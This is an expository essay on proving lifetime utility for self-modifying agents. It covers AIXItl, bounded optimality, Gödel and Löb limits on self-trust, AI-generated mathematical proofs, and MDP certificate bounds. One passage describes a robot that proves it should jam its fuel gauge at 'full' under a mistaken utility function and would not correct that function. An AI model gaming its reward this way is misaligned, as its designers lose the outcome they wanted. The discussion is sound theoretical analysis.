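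Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as O(L·2^L), where L is the maximum length of a proof. Hutter's derivation instead gives O(l_P²·2^(l_P)), because there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking each one takes on the order of l_P² steps. The table shows both times for a computer that performs a billion steps per second, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Maximum proof length | Set-up time with l_P² steps per string | Set-up time with l_P steps per string |
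|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 20 days | 12 hours |
| 50 bits | 89 years | 1.8 years |
| 60 bits | 130,000 years | 2,200 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁷ years | 4 × 10¹⁵ years |

The squared factor matters little compared with the exponential one. In ordinary text, 100 bits are about 12 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer. The set-up happens before the robot meets its environment, so it need not use up any of the robot's life, but people would still have to wait for it to finish.

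Each cycle takes O(2^l·t) time. There are about a million 20-bit programs, so at 1,000 steps each, a cycle takes about a second on the same computer. With 30-bit programs it takes 18 minutes. With 40-bit programs it takes nearly 13 days, so a robot with a life of 10,000 hours could perform only 32 actions. These figures assume the worst case, in which every program of the given length passes the test.

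Hutter thought a direct implementation might work in toy environments and regarded the algorithm as only a first step. He expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor 2^l without giving up generality.

### Three programs compete

Suppose a robot with 10,000 hours to live has three candidate programs. Shuttle drives back and forth between two known fuel depots. Scout uses a clever but hard-to-analyse search method to look for new depots. Boast always outputs the same enormous rating. The numbers below are invented, and the ratings are converted back into units of reward.

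| Program | Expected reward under ξ | Rating | Proof that it never overrates itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 6,000 | 5,500 | Yes |
| Scout | 9,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Boast | 1,000 | 50,000 | None exists |

AIXItl excludes Boast during the set-up and lets Shuttle act. If Shuttle stays in control, the robot earns 6,000 on average, which is 3,000 less than it would have earned with Scout. Without the proof requirement, AIXItl would have chosen Boast, and the robot would have earned only 1,000. The requirement protects the robot from a false rating, but it cannot detect that Scout's rating is much too low.

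AIXItl can change its choice later. Scout receives the robot's inputs even while Shuttle is in control. After 4,000 hours, Scout may have enough data to prove a rating of 4,000 for the remaining 6,000 hours, while Shuttle's rating would be 3,300. AIXItl would then switch to Scout.

AIXItl can also exclude a program because its proof of validity is too long. If a fourth program had a valid rating of 8,500 but its shortest proof was longer than l_P, AIXItl would never run it. Some programs may be valid but have no proof of it in the chosen system of logic.

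Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high ratings. He doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, any program can produce good actions without some justification, but he concedes that it might be impossible to turn that justification into a good estimate of future reward in a reasonable time. This biases the robot towards simple routines whose results are easy to calculate. Scout loses because its results are hard to calculate, even though nothing suggests it would do badly.

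### Ratings are not rewards

Under Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than l_P. This holds in every cycle and after every history, because AIXItl is constructed to always adopt the highest rating available.

The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will earn as much as the first rating. Each rating applies only if the rated program stays in control, but AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle. Suppose a program with a valid rating of 5,500 spends 100 hours driving towards a remote depot. Its next calculation then exceeds the time limit, so its rating falls to 0. A program with a rating of 500 takes over and drives back. The robot may end up with only 500, even though every rating was valid.

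One could close this gap by requiring that no rating exceed the expected next reward plus the same program's expected next rating. Switching to a program with a higher rating could then only raise the bound. Hutter's definition lacks this condition, although methods that calculate bounds from a model rely on similar ones.

Hutter discusses a related difficulty: a program must be able to continue a strategy that another program started. He compares this to taking over from another chess player, which is usually very hard in the middle of a game but easy between games. A robot's life may have no comparable breaks at which one program could easily take over from another.

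### The bound depends on the mixture of worlds

Even a program that stays in control may earn less than its rating, because the rating is a lower bound on average reward over the mixture ξ, and the robot lives in only one world. Suppose two worlds fit everything the robot has seen. In the first, a frozen lake stays frozen, and the shortest program that describes the world has 100 bits. In the second, the ice melts at hour 5,000, and the shortest program has 110 bits. The first world gets 1,024 times the weight of the second because its program is 10 bits shorter.

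A behaviour that depends on crossing the lake earns 9,000 if the ice lasts and 4,500 if it melts. Its weighted average over the two worlds is about 8,996, so a rating of 8,900 would be valid, even though the robot earns only 4,500 if it lives in the world where the ice melts. No observation before hour 5,000 could have corrected the rating, because the two worlds produce the same inputs until then.

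Hutter gives a bound on the prediction errors of ξ. If a computable probability distribution μ describes the true world, the expected squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ, summed over all cycles, stay below ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. If K(μ) is 110 bits, the bound is about 76 plus the constant, however long the robot lives. Large errors must therefore become rare, but the bound does not limit the harm from any one of them, and a single fall through the ice can end the robot's life.

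The result also covers only the sequence of actions the robot actually takes. It doesn't show that ξ accurately predicts what would have happened after other actions, which a robot needs to know to compare behaviours. Hutter adds that predictions several cycles ahead are known to be reliable only when the agent's age is much greater than its horizon. For lifetime utility, the horizon is the whole remaining life. At hour 100 of a 10,000-hour life, the horizon is 99 times the robot's age. The condition holds only near the end of the robot's life, when few decisions remain.

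Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It has too little time to learn to recharge, so he concludes that the designers of such a robot have to give it some knowledge of the world in advance.

### Later work on computing AIXI

Hutter originally believed that an algorithm could approach AIXI's choices by producing trial actions that eventually settled on the right one, although nobody could tell when this had happened. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm can do this for AIXI as usually defined. One problem is ties, because increasingly accurate approximations can keep reversing the order of two actions with exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any policy within a fixed margin of the best avoids this problem, and the paper shows that a computer can approach such an agent's choices even with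 an infinite horizon.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another agent that a computer can approximate in this sense. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero over an endless life. This is little help to a robot that lasts 10,000 hours, because the shortfall may still be large when the robot stops working.

Another approach is to restrict the worlds the agent considers. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) shows that an agent can compute the values of its actions if every world-program in its mixture is certain to finish. The agent then needs no proofs about ratings, but the values still depend on the chosen mixture and may take far too long to compute. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) aims at practical use, with a smaller class of worlds and a planning method that works with limited resources.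 It estimates future reward without proving that the estimates are not too high.

### When the designer supplies the proof

AIXItl assumes very little about the world and pays for this with enormous searches and possibly very low ratings. A designer who knows more about the world can prove much more before the machine is switched on. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed that designers look for the best program a given machine can run, instead of the best conceivable sequence of actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine has a higher expected utility in a specified class of environments:

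l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. Thinking time counts, so a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out gets no credit for it. A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine can run only finitely many programs, but it can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they don't yet know which is best at chess.

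They therefore prove results for a much simpler case, such as a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Each letter is a separate episode, after which the environment resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The total utility is the sum over all letters, so a program that does better on the average letter also does better over the machine's whole life. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of verifying lifetime utility, because a short episode is a fair sample of the machine's life.

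The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. If the deadline is fixed, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

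When the deadline is random, a sequence of procedures can be better than one. In an example from the paper, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has completed. The 7-second procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters, so alone it earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per letter. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second procedure alone also earns 0.25, and no sequence earns more. Over a million letters, the expected total is 250,000, which the designer can calculate before the machine sorts any.

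Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence for various deadline distributions. They tested the algorithms on a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks whose accuracy increased with running time. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed around 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The designer still has to learn the qualities, and for a neural network this normally means testing it. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best procedure with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε_q per episode. The guarantee holds only with high probability, since the training episodes might be unrepresentative.

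A designer who doesn't know the deadline distribution can compensate with faster hardware. The machine runs a series of programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the one before, and stops when the next letter arrives. If each program is the best for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast is enough to match the best program for any deadline distribution.

These proofs give an exact optimum, whereas AIXItl gives only a lower bound, but they assume that episodes do not affect one another. Russell and Subramanian say they have dealt only with very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve among more complex programs. They also note that an agent's own learning may change the distribution of later episodes. The gasoline robot's episodes affect one another from the start, because a depot it empties today will still be empty tomorrow.

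## What proofs of lifetime utility cannot reach

The lever robot could prove that it should switch programs because its axioms set the maximum speed at which any program could press the lever and the minimum resources any rewrite would use. Few real robots will have a world so easy to describe. A useful rewrite may have no proof of its usefulness, or the proof may take longer to find than the robot has left to live. A machine that starts with false premises may be unable to correct them. A machine that installs a new proof searcher faces a limit on what it can prove about its own proofs.

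### Improvements that have no proof

In 1931 Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, including the statement that it is consistent. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine, even with unlimited computing power, must therefore ignore any improvement whose value its axioms are too weak to prove. He adds that one can construct worlds in which the machine never proves a target theorem, which states that switching now has higher utility than carrying on.

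Suppose a robot never wears out, and its utility is its long-run reward per step. It has been pressing the left lever, which gives a reward of 1 each time. The right lever gives 2, but it is connected to a computer that works through every possible proof from the robot's own axioms, and it permanently stops giving rewards if the computer finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the right lever is better. But a proof that the right lever is better would also prove that the axioms are consistent, so the robot can't prove it and keeps pressing the left lever.

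Schmidhuber replies that a real machine only has to deal with the limited number of events in its life. If this robot lived for 10,000 steps, it would only need to know that the computer finds no contradiction in that time. A proof could go through the computer's work one step at a time. For a life of a billion steps, such a proof would be 100,000 times as long, though a shorter one might exist.

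Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of what it computes, such as whether it ever sends the command to drive forward, unless all programs have the property or none do. A particular program, such as the lever robot's, can still have a short proof. Schmidhuber also answers the objection that Rice's theorem, taken to the extreme, might suggest that only trivial improvements are provable. He replies that many respected theorems in machine learning are "trivial" in Rice's sense, and that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, which a machine with a limited life will never encounter.

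The reply works if the axioms limit the length of the robot's life and give computable probabilities. A computer could then list every possible history and add up the rewards, which would answer a question that no algorithm could answer otherwise. But with two possible inputs per step, the list doubles in length at each step, so the answer may come far too late.

Schmidhuber also argues that humans can't do much about a rewrite whose usefulness has no proof, which seems too strong. Engineers often adopt changes because they worked in tests, and they may be right to do so even if nobody could prove the changes useful.

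### Planning with no limit on time

A separate result concerns robots that can't observe the full state of their world. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that it is undecidable whether a planning problem has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold, meaning that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every problem.

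The proof adapts a known result about probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can tell, for every automaton, whether some string brings it to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. If the letters are actions, the string is a plan for a robot that acts without seeing anything.

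The undecidable question is whether a good enough plan exists, though the value of a given plan can be easy to calculate. For a world with 10 states and a plan of 1,000 actions, a computer needs about 100,000 multiplications to calculate the chance of success. It could also try all plans in order of length and would eventually find a good enough one if any existed. If none existed, the search would never end, so it could not establish that there were none.

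Madani and colleagues prove similar results for robots with an endless life, whether the goal is total reward, average reward or avoiding certain states. A Gödel machine compares only two options, but that doesn't necessarily make its task easier. One option is to keep searching, and the value of searching depends on which better programs there are to find.

According to the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the result applies when the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. Schmidhuber's gasoline robot dies within 100 years, so the result does not cover it.

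If the plan's size has a known limit, the question becomes decidable but can still be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* classifies the difficulty of testing and finding small plans, and introduces a problem called E-MAJSAT that captures much of that difficulty. E-MAJSAT involves fixing some of the variables in a logical formula so that the formula is true for most values of the others. The fixed variables represent the plan and the others represent chance events. With 20 variables to fix and 30 left to chance, checking every combination takes about 13 days at a billion checks per second. With 40 and 60, it takes about 40 trillion years.

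### Finding a proof within the robot's life

Schmidhuber cited examples such as the four colour theorem in reply to the objection that automated proving is very hard. He could give a much stronger reply today.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, while the arguments came from the AI system.

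Not all of the October proofs are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

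A Gödel machine would accept only formal proofs, so it could use an unreliable language model to suggest them, and bad suggestions would waste only time. Three hours per proof would be a tiny part of a 10,000-hour life. The real average is probably higher, because this one covers only the results that OpenAI published. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The robot would also need access to the same amount of computing power.

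The success rate matters more. If each family answers one problem, the model solved 372 of 4,000, or about 9%. A mathematician can be very pleased with that, whichever problems were solved, but a robot needs an answer about its own next rewrite, and there is no reason to think that this will be among the easy ones.

Mathematical problems also come with agreed definitions and axioms. In a post on its earlier model GPT-5.2, OpenAI suggested that systems like it could be particularly useful in fields with axiomatic foundations, and warned that they can rely on unstated assumptions. Whether a frozen lake will support a robot at hour 5,000 depends on the weather, the thickness of the ice and the weight of the robot. Somebody has to describe these in axioms before a prover can start work. If the thickness in the axioms is wrong, a faster prover would not reveal the error.

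### Proofs from false axioms

Members of a mailing list on artificial general intelligence discussed this weakness of the Gödel machine in October 2004. Wei Dai warned that the axioms might contain bugs that the machine could not fix, for example if someone defined the utility function carelessly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) agreed in the thread *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that this was a serious problem for AI in general, but he thought it was hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber for it unless he was really planning to build the machine.

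Wei Dai also expected the machine to miss many improvements that it couldn't prove from its axioms. In a comment that Yudkowsky quoted the same day, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, called this a limitation of any AI based on theorem proving. Goertzel suggested that a system able to tolerate contradictions could avoid the limitation, because chance or contact with the world might push it into states that its axioms did not predict. He acknowledged that this carried obvious risks.

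The Gödel machine can change its axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it adds theorems it has already derived so that later proofs are faster. But it has to justify any such change with the axioms it already has. Suppose one of them states that the depot by the river refills every night. The machine might use this axiom to prove that dropping the axiom would save memory, but it has no way to prove that doing so would correct a mistake.

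Evidence that contradicts the axioms can make the problem worse. Suppose the axioms imply that the depot is not empty and also state that the camera is always right. If the robot arrives and its camera shows an empty depot, the machine records the observation as a theorem and then has both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, any statement follows from such a pair, so the searcher could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including one that makes the robot drive off a cliff. The global optimality theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent.

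Schmidhuber's answer is to use probabilities. If the axioms give an event a probability below 1, the event can fail to happen without contradicting them. Suppose they give a 99% chance that the depot refills every night and a 1% chance that its owner has abandoned it. The camera shows an empty depot on 5% of mornings in the first case and on 90% in the second, independently from one morning to the next. The probability that the depot still refills falls from 99% to about 85% after one empty morning, and to about 23% after two. The robot can now prove that it should look elsewhere, and what it has seen doesn't contradict its axioms.

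This corrects a wrong belief only if the axioms allow for the truth. If a truck empties the depot before dawn and refills it at noon, neither hypothesis is right. The robot will conclude that the depot is abandoned and may never come back in the afternoon. A designer can include more hypotheses, up to every computable one, but proofs then become harder because they must account for every hypothesis included.

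The robot also needs some assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats any other on average if all problems in a finite set are equally likely. Schmidhuber fairly replies that this is a very special case, but the robot still needs axioms that rule that case out.

Yudkowsky doubted that adding probability was a small change. An ordinary theorem can prove that a shortcut always gives the same answer as the full calculation. It seemed to him a new type of problem to prove that a shortcut works often enough to be worth using, and he knew of no formal system for doing so. Published proofs about learning in random environments, such as Russell and Subramanian's guarantee for the letter-sorting machine, partly answer this doubt. But the sorter does not reason about its own future proofs, and Yudkowsky expected that kind of reasoning to cause the trouble.

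Probabilities also don't help with a mistaken utility function. Suppose the designers want the robot to live as long as possible and reward it for every hour in which its fuel gauge reads "full". The robot may prove that it should jam the gauge at "full". The proof is correct, and no observation could contradict the utility axioms, because they define what counts as success. The robot would judge any new utility function by the old one, so it has no reason to correct the mistake.

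Even in mathematics, a formal statement can differ from what people take it to mean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, which found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen believes the code does represent a solution. In his post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the Lean code for OpenAI's later Yang–Mills proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. In these cases, people could compare the formal version with a paper or an official problem statement, whereas a robot's designers have to compare its axioms with the world.

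### Approving a successor that uses the same proofs

The mailing-list discussion had begun with a different question, about what a Gödel machine would have to prove before it could switch to a new proof verifier. Yudkowsky thought it would have to prove that any statement the new verifier accepts is true. According to his message of 21 October, Goertzel and Wei Dai replied that it would only have to prove that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one, since the purpose of a new verifier is to work faster.

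Yudkowsky answered that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock, doubling its speed doubles the rate of shocks. The target theorem requires higher utility, so the machine would also have to know that its verifier leads to good decisions.

Adding an axiom that whatever the verifier accepts is true does not solve the problem. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows why. If the system proves "if Prov(P), then P", where Prov(P) means "the system can prove P", then it also proves P itself.

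1. Suppose the system proves "if Prov(P), then P".
2. With Gödel's method, one can construct a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P".
3. If L had a proof, the system could also prove that L had a proof. Together with L, this would give a proof of P. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
4. Combined with the first step, this gives "if Prov(L), then P".
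5. This statement is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
6. The system can now prove Prov(L), and by step 4 it proves P.

The argument works whether or not P is true. If the axiom covers every statement, P can be "0 = 1", and the system proves it. So a machine with this axiom could prove that any rewrite is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows where it arises in a simple model. The agent in this model has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggestion only if the component proves that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. People who believe the axioms can see that this agent never does worse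 than its default, in expectation. But the agent can't use this argument when it considers building a successor of the same design, because it can't assume that what the successor proves is true.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe what could go wrong if the agent could make this assumption. Suppose its only goal is that someone presses a button at some point. It reasons that it need not press the button now, because its next version will either press it or have proved that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. A known last step would remove the paradox, because the final version could not leave the task to another, but Löb's theorem would still apply.

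An agent can get round the obstacle by using a weaker system at each rewrite. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later system add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this very satisfactory. The limit may matter less for a robot with one life of limited length. If the robot makes at most 10,000 decisions, it could start with T₁₀₀₀₀ and never run out. It would still be able to prove less after each rewrite, and its designers would have to trust a much stronger set of axioms at the start.

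Fallenstein found another sequence of systems, in which each can confirm certain conclusions of the next, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. These conclusions must say that some condition holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check each time separately. For example, the condition could be that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of total rewards into this form if the rewards are computable and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. If a life has a known maximum length, the sum could be finite without any discounting, since the weights could be 1 until the limit and 0 afterwards.

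In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested giving the verifier a separate test. The Gödel machine could replace its verifier with any new one that provably accepts only proofs the old one would accept, without having to show that those proofs are correct. Some parts of the machine would have to stay fixed, so it could no longer rewrite all of its code by the same standard. Wei Dai thought carefully chosen axioms would achieve the same thing within Schmidhuber's design, and Yudkowsky asked which axioms those would be.

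An agent could also give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep its properties over time. But Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier probabilistic system that turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

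Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine can't prove that it, or a successor with the same axioms, is consistent. It therefore can't rule out that it is inconsistent, in which case it could accept a proof of anything and, if left unchanged, might by luck adopt the best possible policy. They conclude that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is.

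The machine may be unable to prove a target theorem. This objection is consistent with Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has proved one.

But the conclusion that no rewrite is provable seems too broad. The lever robot switches to a program that contains no proof searcher, so it doesn't need to rely on any later proofs. Its axioms also limit how well any program could do, so the proof holds even if the old searcher is inconsistent and lucky. The objection is more convincing against a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which Schmidhuber considers an easy case. That rewrite is worthwhile only if the searcher's later changes are good, and to prove this in general, the machine would need the assumption that Löb's theorem rules out.

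## Upper and lower bounds calculated from a model

A designer who has a model of the robot and its world can avoid most of the search for a proof. The model lists the situations the robot might be in and the probability of moving from each one to any other. A proof about the robot's lifetime utility can then consist of one number for each situation, and a computer can check the numbers by looking one step ahead.

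### From one step to a whole life

A Markov model consists of states, each describing both the robot and its world, and the probabilities of moving between them. The probabilities assume that the robot follows one fixed behaviour. In each step, the robot receives a reward r(s) for its current state s, then moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s. Death is a state that the robot never leaves and that brings no reward. The rewards in this section are never negative.

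The probabilities can depend only on the current state, but the designer can include the relevant part of the past in that state. Behaviour A in the first section ruined the robot's gearbox after 2,000 hours of use. To describe that, a model needs more states than "working" and "dead", such as a separate state for each hour of use.

A certificate is a function V that gives every state a number and satisfies an inequality at every state. For an upper bound, no number may be negative, and the inequality is

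V(s) ≥ r(s) + E[V(next state) | s]

If it holds everywhere, V(s) is at least the lifetime utility of a robot that starts in s. The proof takes three steps.

1. Apply the inequality to the next state as well. Then V(s) is at least the expected reward from the first two steps plus the expected V of the state after them.
2. Repeat this n times. V(s) is at least the expected reward from the first n steps plus the expected V of the state after n steps.
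3. V is never negative, so the last term can only help. V(s) is therefore at least the expected reward from the first n steps. This is true for every n, so it is also true for the whole life.

Suppose a robot earns a utility of 1 per hour and breaks for good with probability 0.001 at the end of each hour. Let V be 0 for the dead state and 1,000 for the working state. The right side of the inequality for the working state is 1 + 0.999 × 1,000 = 1,000, so the robot's lifetime utility is at most 1,000. The proof doesn't use the length of the robot's life, so the check takes one multiplication and one addition even though the robot may last 5,000 hours.

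The same method works for a robot that can choose between actions, which is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). The inequality then has to hold for every action in every state. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that if it does, V is an upper bound on the expected reward of any behaviour.

This can rule out a huge number of behaviours at once, without the robot having to try any of them. Suppose the robot can choose each hour between working fast, as above, and working carefully, which earns 0.9 and breaks it with probability 0.0005. A robot that always works carefully has a utility of 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800. With V = 1,800 for the working state, careful work gives 0.9 + 0.9995 × 1,800 = 1,800 and fast work gives 1 + 0.999 × 1,800 = 1,799.2. Both satisfy the inequality, so no behaviour earns more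 than 1,800 on average, even one that switches between fast and careful work according to a complicated plan.

### Why lower bounds need an extra condition

An upper bound can show that a behaviour is not worth adopting. To show that a behaviour is good enough, the robot needs a lower bound. It seems natural to reverse the inequality:

V(s) ≤ r(s) + E[V(next state) | s]

This isn't sufficient. Suppose V is 100 in the dead state, where the true future reward is 0. A dead robot earns nothing and stays dead, so the inequality still holds, since 100 ≤ 0 + 100. This error also allows V to be 1,100 in the working state, because 1 + 0.999 × 1,100 + 0.001 × 100 = 1,100, although the robot's true utility is 1,000.

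The proof for upper bounds shows what goes wrong. After n steps, the reversed inequality gives

V(s) ≤ expected reward from the first n steps + E[V(state after n steps)]

Dropping the last term earlier only weakened the upper bound. Here the term has to shrink to 0, or V(s) may include reward that the robot never receives. If V is 100 in the dead state, the term approaches 100 as the probability that the robot has died approaches 1.

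For models with finitely many states, Chatterjee and colleagues correct the rule by adding two conditions. V must be 0 in every state from which the robot will never earn anything again, and it must be finite in every state from which the robot is certain to reach such a state. The second condition is necessary because an infinite V for the working state also satisfies the inequality. Together the conditions are sufficient because V then has a finite maximum B over the states covered by the second condition, and the leftover term is at most B times the probability that the robot is still earning after n steps.

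A model with infinitely many states needs more than this. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a small random program. In each round, the program stops with probability ½ and otherwise adds 1 to a number that starts at 0. A second variable counts the rounds but doesn't affect the result. The number ends at 1 on average, yet a candidate lower bound that starts at 2 satisfies the reversed inequality, because part of the candidate doubles every round while the chance of reaching the next round halves.

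The same trick works on the robot if its state includes its age. Let V be 0 when the robot is dead and 1,000 + C/0.999ᵏ when it is working at hour k. The inequality holds for every positive C, so setting C to 999,000 would "prove" that a new robot has a utility of a million. V is always finite and is correct for the dead state, but its C/0.999ᵏ term grows exactly as fast as the robot's chance of survival falls.

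Hark and colleagues give three conditions, each of which rules this out in their setting, where a program runs until it stops and the question is the expected value of some quantity at that moment. The quantity could be a robot's total reward. One condition is a fixed limit on the number of steps. Another is that the program stops after finitely many steps on average and that the candidate's expected change in a single step never exceeds some constant. The third is that the program is certain to stop and that both the quantity and the candidate have an upper limit. (The first two also come with some technical requirements.)

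Schmidhuber's gasoline robot meets the first condition because it dies within 100 years. If the state includes the robot's age and V is 0 at death, any finite V that satisfies the reversed inequality is a lower bound.

If the robot's life has a fixed limit, lower-bound certificates also remove the risk that Hutter's AIXItl takes when it switches programs. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are lower-bound certificates for two behaviours, and the robot always follows the behaviour whose certificate has the higher value in its current state. If V₁ is higher in state s, then V₁(s) is at most the reward plus the expected V₁ of the next state, which is at most the reward plus the expected maximum of V₁ and V₂ there. The maximum is therefore a certificate for the switching robot, so switching can't bring its utility below the bound it had at the start.

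### When the probabilities are uncertain

A designer will rarely know a robot's probability of breaking precisely enough to distinguish 0.001 from 0.0011. Suppose the designer knows only that the probability lies between 0.0008 and 0.00125. The robot's utility is 1 divided by the probability, so the utility lies between 800 and 1,250. To verify the upper bound, the designer only has to check the certificate at the lowest probability, where 1 + 0.9992 × 1,250 = 1,250. To verify the lower bound, the designer only has to check it at the highest probability, where 1 + 0.99875 × 800 = 800.

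These bounds also hold if the probability varies from hour to hour within its range, perhaps with the weather, because the inequality holds at each step for any probability in that range.

*Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* introduced models in which every probability has a range. For a given behaviour, its method calculates the narrowest interval that contains each state's value under every exact model within those ranges. Researchers now usually call these models interval MDPs. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents software that solved a set of examples with substantially less time and memory than earlier tools.

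If the utility intervals for two behaviours don't overlap, the robot can rank them without knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose careful work breaks the robot with a probability between 0.0004 and 0.0006 per hour. The lifetime utility of careful work is then at least 0.9/0.0006 = 1,500, which is more than the upper bound of 1,250 for fast work.

One behaviour may be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Suppose fast work breaks the robot with an unknown probability h between 0.0004 and 0.0016, and careful work always halves h. Fast work earns between 625 and 2,500, and careful work earns between 1,125 and 4,500. These intervals overlap, but careful work earns 1.8 times as much for every possible h. An interval model loses this information because it treats the two probabilities as unrelated, whereas a parametric model writes both as formulas in h. *Supermartingale Certificates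 for Parametric MDPs* (2026) extends certificates to parametric models.

Ranges are also useful when the model simplifies a continuous world. A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so designers often divide the floor into cells and treat each cell as one state. According to *IMPaCT* (2024), the known error of an ordinary MDP built this way grows without limit as the time span increases, so the MDP is impractical for questions about an endless future. In an interval model, the ranges can cover the differences between positions within a cell, so the bounds remain correct however many steps the robot takes.

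To narrow the range for the breakdown rate to between 0.0008 and 0.00125 per hour with 95% confidence, the designer would need to observe about 77 breakdowns, which would take about 77,000 hours of operation. A robot breaks down only once, so the designer has to get this evidence from other robots, from tests of individual parts or from knowledge of the materials. If the range includes 0, meaning that the robot might never break down, there is no finite upper bound unless something else limits the robot's life.

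### Calculations that stop too early

A certificate is easy to check once it has been found. Finding one takes a line of algebra for a model with two states. For a large model, the usual method is value iteration, which starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces each V(s) with r(s) + E[V(next state)], or with the highest such value if there are several actions. After n rounds, V is the expected reward over the next n steps, so it approaches the lifetime utility from below.

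PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for analysing such models, by default use value iteration, which can stop too early. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that it typically stops once two successive results differ by less than the desired accuracy, but the remaining changes can still add up to more than that.

The error can be large for the robot that earns 1 per hour. After n rounds, V for the working state is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), so each change is 0.999 times the one before. The change first falls below 0.01 in round 4,604, when V is about 990. The limit is 1,000, so the error is about 10, a thousand times the desired accuracy.

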